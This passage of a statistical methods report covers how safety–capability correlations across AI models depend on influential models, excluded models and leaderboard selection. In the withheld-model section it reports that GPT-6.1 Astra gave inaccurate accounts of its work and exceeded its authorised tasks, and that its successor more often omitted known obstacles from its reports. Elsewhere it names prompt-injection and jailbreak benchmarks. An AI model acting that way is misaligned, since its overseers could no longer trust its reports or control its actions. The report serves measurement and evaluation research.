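# Influential models and population composition in AI safety–capability correlation estimates

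## What a safety–capability correlation measures and what one model contributes to it

A safety–capability correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the safety scores of a set of AI models follow the models' general ability. The safety score is a model's result on a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Throughout, a higher score means a safer model. The capability score measures general ability, using either the accuracy on a single exam-like test or a summary of several. Researchers usually have both scores for ten to forty models. A correlation near 1 means that the most capable models also get the best safety scores. Near 0, capability doesn't predict how the models rank on safety, and below 0, more capable models tend to get worse safety scores.

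People compute the safety–capability correlation to check whether a higher safety score reflects more than general improvement. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models get better at everything, a developer can train a larger model and present its higher score as a safety advance. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives this practice its name and proposes the correlation as a test for it. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether its scores rise with capability. "Truthfulness", for example, can mean factual accuracy or honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured the two separately on 27 models and found that accuracy rose steeply with training compute (a correlation of 0.873), while honesty, defined as not knowingly stating falsehoods under pressure, fell (−0.599).

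### The Safetywashing method

Ren and colleagues start from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per ability benchmark. Their main analysis uses 26 chat models, all with downloadable weights, and 12 benchmarks, among them MMLU (multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects) and GSM8K (school maths word problems). They rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not swamp the others. Then they run a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. With $B_{ij}$ for the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ for the weights, the capability score is

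$$\text{capability}_i=\sum_j w_j B_{ij},$$

where the weights, whose squares add up to 1, make the variance of this sum as large as possible. For the chat models this first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the whole table, which is the case for treating ability as one number at all. The last step is to run the same models on a safety benchmark, flip the score where necessary so that higher means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation (a correlation of rank orders) between the two columns.

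Correlations with capabilities are reported here as percentages, so a coefficient of 0.822 appears as 82.2%. That was the result for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For sycophancy, the habit of repeating back the answer a user prefers, it was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

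For comparison, Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 67.5% between pairs of ability benchmarks. This comparison is slightly unfair because the 82.2% figure is a benchmark's correlation with the sum of twelve ability benchmarks, which is less noisy than a single one. A closer comparison is with each ability benchmark's correlation with the capability score. These correlations range from 61.5% (MATH) to 89.7% (MedQA), though they are somewhat inflated because each benchmark is part of the score. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are well inside that range, so the conclusion holds.

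The threshold is less well supported, since Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low without deriving that cutoff. They also list sycophancy under "low correlations" in one place and under significant negative correlations in another. A coefficient of −0.668 isn't low in any useful sense, because capability predicts the score about as well as one capability benchmark predicts another, but in the opposite direction. The size and sign of a correlation therefore need to be interpreted separately.

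Since then, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) has found across 53 models that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. *PropensityBench* (2025), however, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and LMArena Elo, a widely used rating of general language ability.

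### One term per model

Write $x_i$ for the capability score of model $i$, $y_i$ for its safety score, and $n$ for the number of models. The Pearson correlation, the ordinary coefficient for straight-line relationships, is a sum with one term for each model:

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k(x_k-\bar x)^2\;\sum_k(y_k-\bar y)^2}}$$

The denominator is the same for every model, so the size of a model's term depends only on how far it is from the two means. A model with average capability contributes nothing to the sum, whatever its safety score. A model far from both means adds a lot if it is above both or below both, and subtracts a lot if it is above one and below the other. Because the two distances are multiplied, a model twice as far from both means as another contributes four times as much.

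The Spearman correlation puts the same formula to work on ranks. The weakest model gets capability rank 1, the next gets 2, and so on, likewise for safety, and models with equal scores share the average of their ranks. Without ties the formula shortens to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025), a paper on pruned vision-language models, credits this form to Spearman (1904) and applies it to six models, with a result of 0.8857. On six models that corresponds to squared rank differences that add up to just 4. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ordering of six already costs 0.057 (own arithmetic).

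Ranking the scores limits how much one model can contribute to the correlation. In a Pearson correlation, one model's term can be as large as $(n-1)/n$, or 0.96 with 26 models, so in the extreme case one model supplies nearly the whole coefficient. In a Spearman correlation without ties, the maximum is $3(n-1)/(n(n+1))$, which is 0.11 with 26 models but still 0.36 with six.

In the Safetywashing roster, the weakest chat model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has a capability score of −7.56, against −4.54 for the next weakest and a mean of zero. It alone accounts for 25% of the total squared spread in capability among the 26 models. After conversion to ranks, its share drops to 11%, the same as the strongest model's (own arithmetic from the published scores). Ren and colleagues' choice of Spearman therefore protects their estimates a good deal, but not completely, because the weights $w_j$ also come from the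 same 26 models. A proper test of what a model contributes has to redo the rescaling, the principal component and the final correlation without it.

### Outlier, leverage, influence

People call any model that looks strange on the plot an "outlier", but a model can look strange in different ways, which affect the results differently. Suppose five models have capability scores of 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55 and safety scores of 50, 45, 55, 65 and 60. A straight line fitted to them rises by 0.8 safety points per capability point, and the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 0.80. The table shows how adding a sixth model changes these figures, depending on where it lies.

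| Sixth model (capability, safety) | Slope of the line | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outlier with average ability (45, 85) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| High leverage, on the line (95, 95) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| High leverage, far off the line (95, 40) | −0.18 | −0.42 | 0.03 |

An outlier is a model whose safety score is far from what its capability score predicts. The model at (45, 85) is 30 points above the line. Because its capability score is exactly average, it can't change the line's slope or the sign of the correlation, but it widens the spread of the safety scores and so halves the Pearson correlation.

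A model's leverage is the distance of its capability score from the roster's mean, regardless of its safety score. The greater the distance, the more the model can pull the fitted line. The model at (95, 95) has high leverage and lies exactly on the line fitted to the other five. Adding it raises the Pearson correlation from 0.80 to 0.97. This effect is easy to overlook because people rarely look for influential models among those that fit the trend.

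An influential model is one whose removal changes the estimate materially. The model at (95, 40) is influential because it has an extreme ability score and lies far from the line. Including it turns a strong positive Pearson correlation negative. The Spearman correlation changes less but still falls from 0.80 to nearly zero. Influence depends on which estimate is used, however. The model at (45, 85) doesn't affect the slope but strongly affects the Pearson correlation.

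The terms $c_i$ are useful for identifying models that may be influential, but measuring a model's influence requires deleting it and recomputing the correlation. In the roster with the model at (95, 40), that model's term is −0.52 and the other five terms add up to +0.09. Deleting the model gives a correlation of +0.80, not +0.09, because the terms for the remaining five are then computed from their own means and spread.

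Published correlations can also depend on a single model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) correlated the tendency to accept statements as true with the rate of giving in to false pressure across six models. The coefficient was −0.16 (p = 0.77), and the paper attributes even this weak correlation mainly to one model, GPT-4.1, whose position was extreme. Neither variable is a capability score, but the correlation is calculated in the same way. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) did correlate capability with a measure of misalignment. In one of its three test environments, the correlation depended on the weakest model, Qwen-0.5B, and dropped to 0.10 in the worst case of removing a single model.

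### The roster and the population behind it

Everything so far concerns the roster, the list of models that enter the calculation. Readers mostly care about the wider model population that the estimate is meant to describe, such as all chat models on the market or the models that developers will release next year. "On these 26 models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic" is a fixed-roster description, true or false of those 26 models alone. Inferring from it that sycophancy gets worse as models in the population get more capable requires an argument that the 26 represent that population.

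That argument gets harder to make as time passes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted sycophancy against release date and found only a small, statistically insignificant rise since 2024 (p = 0.136). Release date is not a capability score, so this result doesn't refute the older −66.8% figure, but it does give some reason not to quote it as a fact about current models.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, are unusually strict about the distinction. They label their correlations between safety benchmarks and knowledge tests as fixed-roster descriptions, not tests about a population. Their data show why. The R-Judge benchmark asks a model to judge records of AI agents at work, and one of their safety scores is specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless. Specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 on the first nine models,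 but at 0.16 on 20 models. Both numbers are correct for their rosters, but anyone who had stopped at nine models would have reported that specificity mostly measured general knowledge.

Chance alone can produce a large correlation when the sample contains only a few models. Wang and colleagues took two safety scores whose correlation across 18 models was +0.02 and drew random subsets of seven models. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least +0.5 or at most −0.5.

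Some users need only a fixed-roster description. A company that must choose among 18 models and has tested all of them doesn't need to generalize to a wider population, though it still needs accurate scores.

### Few questions and few models

Scores are inaccurate partly because tests have too few questions, and adding questions reduces this error. On 817 independent right-or-wrong questions, the number in TruthfulQA, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 1.7 percentage points. Ten times as many questions would lower that maximum to about 0.6 (own arithmetic). This random noise tends to pull a correlation towards zero because it changes the order of models with similar scores.

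The small number of models is a separate source of error. Fisher's z-transformation, the usual way to approximate a correlation's uncertainty, depends on the number of models and not on the number of questions. For a coefficient of 0.40 from 26 models, which is the threshold for "low", it gives a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.68. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in education, reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability across nine models, for which the interval is −0.82 to +0.41 (own arithmetic in both cases). These intervals are probably too narrow, because the approximation treats the models as independent random draws, and models from one developer often share data and training methods.

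Papers often report an interval without making clear which of these errors it covers. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random with replacement, recomputes the result each time and takes the spread as the uncertainty. The error it covers depends on what is redrawn. Desai and colleagues redraw test items for one part of their analysis and whole families of models for another. Redrawing items estimates how much the result would change with other questions for the same models, while redrawing families gives some indication of how it would change with other models. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction but redraw developers instead of families, and they point out that neither procedure covers the variation from running the same model again.

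A correlation can also have many more data points than models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and correlated accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU with the success rate of attacks. The coefficient was −0.47 over the 100 combinations of model and language, but −0.03 after subtracting each model's average and each language's average. Nearly all of the association therefore came from differences between models and between languages. The sample size for differences between models is ten, so the 100 combinations are not a large sample for testing whether more capable models resist attacks better.

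## Recording which models could be tested and which were left out

With so few models in a roster, which ones are missing matters a great deal. The first step is therefore to state which model population the estimate should describe, list its models, and give a reason for each one left out of the roster.

A good description of the population is specific enough for a stranger to draw up the same list of models. "Chat models that anyone could use through a public API on 1 September 2026" is specific enough (an API is an interface through which other software sends requests to a model), but "current language models" is not. Details that look minor can greatly affect the result. Ren and colleagues analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, separately from 26 chat models from the same eight developers. On a version of TruthfulQA that scores whether a model's free-text answers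 are true, the correlation with capability was 74.7% for the base models and 32.8% for the chat models. Under the paper's 40% threshold, only the chat models' correlation counts as low.

### How eligible models drop out

A model's access class describes how outsiders can use it: through downloadable weights, through a public API, through restricted access, or not at all.

Models with downloadable weights are the most convenient for research. Their weights files never change, so anyone can repeat the test years later. Test software can also read the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, which some multiple-choice tests require and many APIs don't provide. But a set of models limited to downloadable weights excludes every developer that keeps its weights private, including the makers of the strongest models.

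Researchers can test many of those models through a public API, but with less control, because the provider can change what runs behind it. Wang and colleagues ran their later tests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different providers. They warn that they didn't fix the routing or the providers' model versions, so a repeat of the tests might run on slightly different systems.

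Under restricted access, the developer lets only approved organisations use the model. Everyone else depends on the scores the developer publishes for the tests it chose to run.

Providers retire old models, which are usually weaker, so a set of models assembled through APIs today is missing part of the low end of the capability range. Access can also end suddenly. EAIWorld reported that in June 2026, the week after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered all access to it suspended under export control rules. Anyone who had scheduled tests for those days had to leave it out.

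More capable models tend to cost more. tbreak lists the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output. Strong models also work for longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 engineering tasks on which the strongest models often spend close to 20 hours per task. With five attempts per task, that is up to 3,400 hours for one model (own arithmetic). A small team with a fixed budget will probably skip the strongest models first.

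The last reason a model may be left out is that the test fails to run on it. Test software requires answers in a certain format or tool calls made in a certain way, and a model that doesn't meet these requirements gets no score. Papers tend to mention these failures in an appendix, if at all.

### The Safetywashing roster

All 26 chat models in the Safetywashing analysis are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. Eight are from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series and five are from Meta. Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, supply three each. Google, 01.AI and DeepSeek supply two each, and Databricks supplies one. The list includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the correlations describe chat models with open weights as of mid-2024, not the closed models most people were using at the time.

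Ren and colleagues say they chose a diverse set of model classes so that no single architecture would skew the results. But the models are unevenly distributed across developers. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models make up 31% of the set but account for 45% of the total squared spread in capability, because they range from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters and include four of the six weakest models (own arithmetic from the published scores). If Alibaba's safety training was unusual in 2024, its effect would look a lot like an effect of low capability in this set.

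The correlations in one table don't all use the same 26 models either. Ren and colleagues include two tests of how well answers please people: MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous answers. They report each test's correlation with the capability score and with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

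| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Compute estimates were available for only 21 of the 26 models, and the Chatbot Arena correlations left out models that were not available there. The four coefficients may therefore describe four different sets of models. Part of the 17-point gap between the rows could come from the models missing from Chatbot Arena rather than from the two tests. An easy fix would be to report the number of models beside every coefficient and also compute all four on the models they have in common.

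### An audit that documents its losses

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published an audit of whether a developer choosing a model for an agent can use one safety benchmark in place of another. They tested 22 endpoints (an endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a model, together with the version, settings and filters behind it) from nine developers, all released in 2024–25. Many more models fit that description, so the initial roster was already a selection.

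The audit used R-Judge (571 records) and three safety benchmarks in which the model itself acts as an agent. InjecAgent (300 items) tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads, and AgentDojo (100 items) tests the same thing in a simulated workplace. AgentHarm (44 tasks) tests whether an agent carries out harmful jobs. Wang and colleagues calculated the capability score by averaging the standardised accuracies on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. They measured these accuracies themselves instead of copying the developers' figures, so every model answered the same questions under the same conditions.

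All 22 endpoints got an InjecAgent score, 21 got an R-Judge score, and 19 got an AgentHarm score. Eighteen completed all three. Only five got an AgentDojo score, too few for any estimate.

Four of the 22 models were left out, leaving 18. Qwen3-32B gave unreadable verdicts on 21% of the R-Judge records, above the 10% limit. Command-R, Qwen-2.5-7B and, by elimination from the published tables, DeepSeek-R1 had no valid AgentHarm result. Command-R was Cohere's only model, so the final roster has none from Cohere. Qwen went from three models to one, while OpenAI kept all six, raising its share of the roster from 27% to 33% (own calculation).

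Wang and colleagues later tried 25 more candidates in two rounds, without the benchmarks that require tool use, bringing the total to 47. Of these, 46 have a score on at least one test, and 41 have scores on both capability tests. Across the nine tests, these 46 models have scores for 262 of the 414 possible combinations of model and test. The two totals are this report's own arithmetic.

Many of the newer candidates that were left out would probably rank near the top of the capability range. GPT-5 gave a valid verdict on only 20.1% of the R-Judge records. Gemini-2.5-Pro stopped after 228 of the 571 records and never produced a valid capability score. Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models either gave usable answers to fewer than half of the capability questions or kept reasoning without end. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the exclusions to a poor fit between the test software and the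 providers' routes, but the sample still lacks these models.

Wang and colleagues fixed the candidate models and exclusion rules for the second round before collecting any results, and the rules used only technical records such as the share of usable answers. This is good practice, since it stops researchers from dropping models whose scores they dislike. It doesn't make the remaining models representative, because a rule that ignores safety scores can still remove models that share another trait, such as long reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that no outside party timestamped their rules, so readers have to take the order of events on trust.

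### Answers that cannot be scored

A model can also be included in a benchmark with some of its outputs missing. InjecAgent's official score excludes invalid outputs and measures how often the model resisted the attack in the rest. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models and correlated with capability at +0.55. Weaker models broke the format more often, so the excluded outputs were not a random sample.

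Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 outputs were valid, and it resisted the attack in 37 of those. Excluding the invalid outputs gives a robustness of 31.9%. They could also be counted as safe, on the argument that an agent producing gibberish hasn't obeyed the attacker, or, in the worst case, as successful attacks. Wang and colleagues publish the scores under all three treatments, so we can compare their effects on the safety–capability correlation. The last column of the table uses the developers' reported GPQA accuracy as the capability score for the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks (own arithmetic).

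| Invalid outputs | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Spearman correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 31.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Counted as successful attacks | 12.3% | 70.3% | 0.56 |
| Counted as safe | 73.7% | 71.3% | 0.23 |

The same outputs from the same 18 models give a correlation of 0.23 or 0.56, depending on how invalid outputs are scored. Only the first is "low" by the Safetywashing threshold. Llama-3.1-8B overtakes Gemini-2.5-Flash if its invalid outputs count as safe. Wang and colleagues found that the scoring choice did not change their qualitative conclusions, but those concerned how InjecAgent relates to other outcomes after adjusting for capability. The raw correlation with capability is more sensitive to this choice, because capability also predicts which outputs are invalid.

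When a model has no score on a test, researchers can try every value the score could have had. Wang and colleagues did this for Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B on AgentHarm. They compared AgentHarm with a jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get around refusals. After adjusting for capability, the correlation was 0.72 without the two models and stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 when they were included, whatever scores they were given. Researchers can run this check only if they know which models are missing and have their other scores.

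### Restricted releases in late 2026

Developers now release some of their strongest models in more than one form, and which form a user can access depends on what they want to do with it. In June 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available but gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 1 September it also released the successor in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which AWS (2026) offers to all its cloud customers. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access only to users it has vetted. At first these were certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

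Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework. Fortune (2026) reported that a limited set of enterprise customers would get it first, and that the version for ordinary subscribers and API users would refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. A small group of testers got the full capabilities, but OpenAI declined to tell Fortune who they were. OpenAI had already split an earlier model in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol that vetted defenders can use.

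Restricted access to the strongest models is better for an outside researcher than no access. But these models are then tested in their most restricted form, and the restrictions are tightest in areas that many safety benchmarks cover. On a benchmark of harmful hacking requests, the most capable models would get high safety scores partly because of the filters around them. That would probably raise the safety–capability correlation, which could be quite different if the models were tested without their filters.

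### The deployed configuration as the unit of observation

Wang and colleagues treat each "recorded endpoint/version" as one observation. For the newest models, it is best to be more specific and record the deployed configuration, meaning the weights plus the safeguards, standing instructions, tools and settings used in the test. Naming the model is no longer enough, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights.

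A model's configuration can noticeably change its score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The gap is about two standard errors, so some of it may be noise, but it is larger than the gap between Fable 5.1 and a different model, Claude Opus 5 (52.3%). More effort can also lower a score. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort because it made more unrequested changes at higher settings.

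Safety scores also depend on the configuration. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, another model can take over the conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 took over after cybersecurity blocks and Opus 5 after blocks related to biology or AI research. This made several scores slightly worse in an audit of about 720 simulated scenarios, because the replacement sometimes behaved less well. A safety score for "Fable 5.1" can therefore be an average over three models. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved the handling of harmful requests, so tests through the website and the bare API can give different results. Results can also depend on the account used for testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and a researcher who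 sends thousands of harmful test prompts might well be flagged.

Researchers who copy scores from developers' documents can easily mix configurations. Anthropic reports a score of 81.2% for Fable 5.1 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but it ran the MASK honesty test on Mythos 5.1. Entering both scores in one spreadsheet row pairs the capability of one configuration with the honesty of another. The name "Mythos 5.1" also refers to more than one configuration. Anthropic describes it in one place as having no safeguards, but in the audit with safeguards switched on, it had every filter except the one for cybersecurity.

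The configuration that belongs in the roster depends on the target population. If the estimate is about models the public can use, the roster should list Fable 5.1 with its filters and replacements active. Mythos 5.1 is a closer match for an estimate of what the weights can do, if the researcher can get access. Both configurations have the same weights, so entering them as separate models counts those weights twice.

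### A template for the exclusion log

Every eligible configuration should appear in either the roster or the log, so the two counts must add up to the length of the original list. The first five lines below come from the audit by Wang and colleagues. A study begun in autumn 2026 might add the last line.

| Configuration | Filter | Recorded reason | Missing from | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
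| Qwen3-32B | Failure to run | 21% of verdicts unreadable, limit 10% | R-Judge | Known |
| Command-R | Failure to run | No valid tool-use result; model and routing faults indistinguishable | AgentHarm | Known |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Failure to run | Unstable long answers on GPQA | All correlations with capability | Incomplete |
| MiniMax-M3 | Failure to run | Answers cut off | Test of blackmail and leaking; kept in the jailbreak test | Known |
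| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Failure to run | Routing incompatibility | All analyses | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Restricted access | Vetted users only; same weights as Fable 5.1 | All analyses | Developer's figures only |

A full log also needs the exact version name, date, access route, safeguards and effort setting for every configuration, including those kept in the analysis. It should record whether the researcher decided on each exclusion before or after seeing the model's safety score. An exclusion made afterwards may be justified, but readers will want to see the estimate with that model included.

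The last column is the quickest way to see whether the missing models cluster at one end of the capability range. It is also the column people are most likely to leave out, because looking up the capability of a model that isn't in the analysis seems pointless. A developer's own capability figure is good enough for this check, as long as it stays out of the estimate itself.

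## Checking a leaderboard sample for missing and hand-picked models

An exclusion log covers only the models that the researcher considered. Many studies take their list of models, or at least the capability scores, from a public leaderboard, where other people have already made most of the choices about which models appear. Developers decide which models to submit, and the leaderboard's operators decide which ones to stop testing.

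### How a leaderboard gets its list

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, where a statistical model turns users' votes between pairs of answers into an Arena score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard for January 2024 to April 2025. They combined about two million votes with the leaderboard page's public revision history, which together covered 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models that never reached the public list.

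In those three months, Meta had 27 private variants on the site, Google had 10 and academic labs had none. Meta's variants came just before the launch of Llama 4, and Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for image tasks. A developer with many private variants could publish the score of the best one and withdraw the rest.

Picking the best of several variants raises the score even if the variants are identical, because each score contains random noise from the votes. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, so noise alone could explain the 17-point gap. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average (own arithmetic). The gain can be larger when the variants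 differ. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are harder to use because it reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

Models also disappear after being listed. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped including 205 of the 243 models in comparisons, without giving notice. The official list of retired models had 47 names, some of them among the 205. At most 38 models were left in normal rotation. Of the 205, 64% had open weights or were fully open source.

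The official policy allowed the site to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer members, or if more than three providers offered better-scoring models at the same price or less. A rule like this removes weak models by design. The sample can then include only models that developers released and the operators listed and kept, a distortion called survivorship.

Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, welcoming the feedback and promising improvements but disputing some of the figures. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The difference is mostly one of definition, because the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from open-weight models (29.7%), and together these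 come close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also rejected the claim that private testing can add 100 points or more. Neither objection concerns the counts of private variants or retired models, which matter most for a correlation.

Private testing inflates Arena scores for some developers and not for others. If a researcher uses these scores to measure capability, whether the inflation raises or lowers the safety–capability correlation depends on whether the favored developers' models are safer than average. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one behind the public API, so an Arena score and a safety test run through the API can describe different versions of a model.

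### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore asked how many hidden variants there could be before luck became a plausible explanation for a published lead. They assume that every hidden variant is exactly as good as the competitor, and calculate the probability that the best of them would still lead by the published margin through luck. They then find the largest number of variants that keeps this probability within the usual 5% limit.

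How much picking the best of several variants raises the score depends on how similarly the variants score. Near-copies rise and fall together, so picking the best of them gains little. In one of Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants needed the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. The similarity is hard to estimate. In a family of five small Qwen models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the average score that determines the ranking. GSM8K made up 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the noise in that average. When they resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation for the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

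Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. Of 394 claims that a model beats the next one down from another provider, 391 failed an ordinary significance test before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, which passes the ordinary test. With 27 hidden variants, a number taken from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, that lead would hold up only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. Yang and Chen don't claim that anyone tested that many variants for this leaderboard. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every correction.

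Their result is about leads, and it is less worrying for a correlation. Swapping two neighbours in the capability ranking of 26 models changes the Spearman correlation by at most 0.017 (own arithmetic), so random swaps between neighbours have a limited effect. Selection has a larger effect if it lifts all of one developer's models by several places or removes a certain kind of model altogether.

### A model withheld for its safety results

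GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a developer withholding a model because of its safety results. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but shelved it in late September. It was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

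OpenAI never released it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead, nearly two months later. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also adjusted the new model's refusals after seeing that it had become easier to jailbreak. This kind of selection is less visible because the released version differs from the one that did badly.

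A leaderboard at the end of 2026 can therefore show GPT-6 Astra followed by a more capable model with similar alignment results, but omit GPT-6.1 Astra, which is also more capable but had worse results. Whether this omission is a bias depends on the model population. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't belong in an estimate about models that the public can use. But it is one of the most informative models for estimating what happens to safety when developers train more capable models, and it is missing because of its safety results. In the five-model example at the start, adding one very capable model with a low safety score changed the Pearson correlation from 0.80 to −0.42, so withholding such a model would change it back to 0.80.

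### Selection on capability alone

When a leaderboard drops its weakest models, the remaining ones cover a narrower range of capability and the correlation usually shrinks. This effect is called range restriction, and a formula gives its size under certain assumptions.

Suppose that in the whole population, safety follows capability along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line at every capability level. Let $r$ be the correlation, and let $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ be the standard deviations of capability and safety. The line then has slope $b=r\sigma_y/\sigma_x$, and the scatter has variance $(1-r^2)\sigma_y^2$.

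Now suppose the leaderboard lists only some of these models and chooses them by capability alone. The standard deviation of capability changes to $u\sigma_x$, so $u$ is the ratio of the listed models' standard deviation to the population's. The slope and the scatter stay the same. Among the listed models, the variance of safety is therefore

$$b^2u^2\sigma_x^2+(1-r^2)\sigma_y^2=\sigma_y^2\,(1-r^2+r^2u^2).$$

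A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of capability, divided by the standard deviation of safety. For the listed models this gives

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r=0.7$ and $u=0.5$, the listed models have a correlation of 0.44. If capability is normally distributed and the leaderboard keeps only the top half of the models, a correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.51. It falls to 0.42 if only the top fifth remain and to 0.37 if only the top tenth remain (own arithmetic). A benchmark that closely follows capability could therefore fall below the 40% threshold in *Safetywashing* only because the leaderboard retired its weaker models.

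Retiring even one model can noticeably lower the correlation. Removing Qwen1.5-0.5B alone from the *Safetywashing* roster would cut the standard deviation of capability by about 12%, and the formula would then lower a Pearson correlation of 0.70 to 0.65 (own arithmetic). A leaderboard with mostly very weak and very strong models has a $u$ above 1, which exaggerates the correlation instead. With $u=1.5$, 0.70 becomes 0.83.

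The formula also works in reverse. Replacing $r$ with the listed models' correlation and $u$ with $1/u$ estimates the correlation in the whole population, and turns 0.44 back into 0.70. This requires the missing models' capability scores but not their safety scores.

However, the assumptions can easily fail. If many models score close to 100% on the safety benchmark, the relationship isn't a straight line and the scatter isn't equal. The formula also assumes that models were selected on the same capability score used in the correlation. If operators retire models by Arena score while the researcher uses MMLU, selection on MMLU is only indirect and the formula is an approximation. The formula is meant for Pearson correlations, so it is an even rougher approximation for Spearman correlations.

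### Selection on both scores

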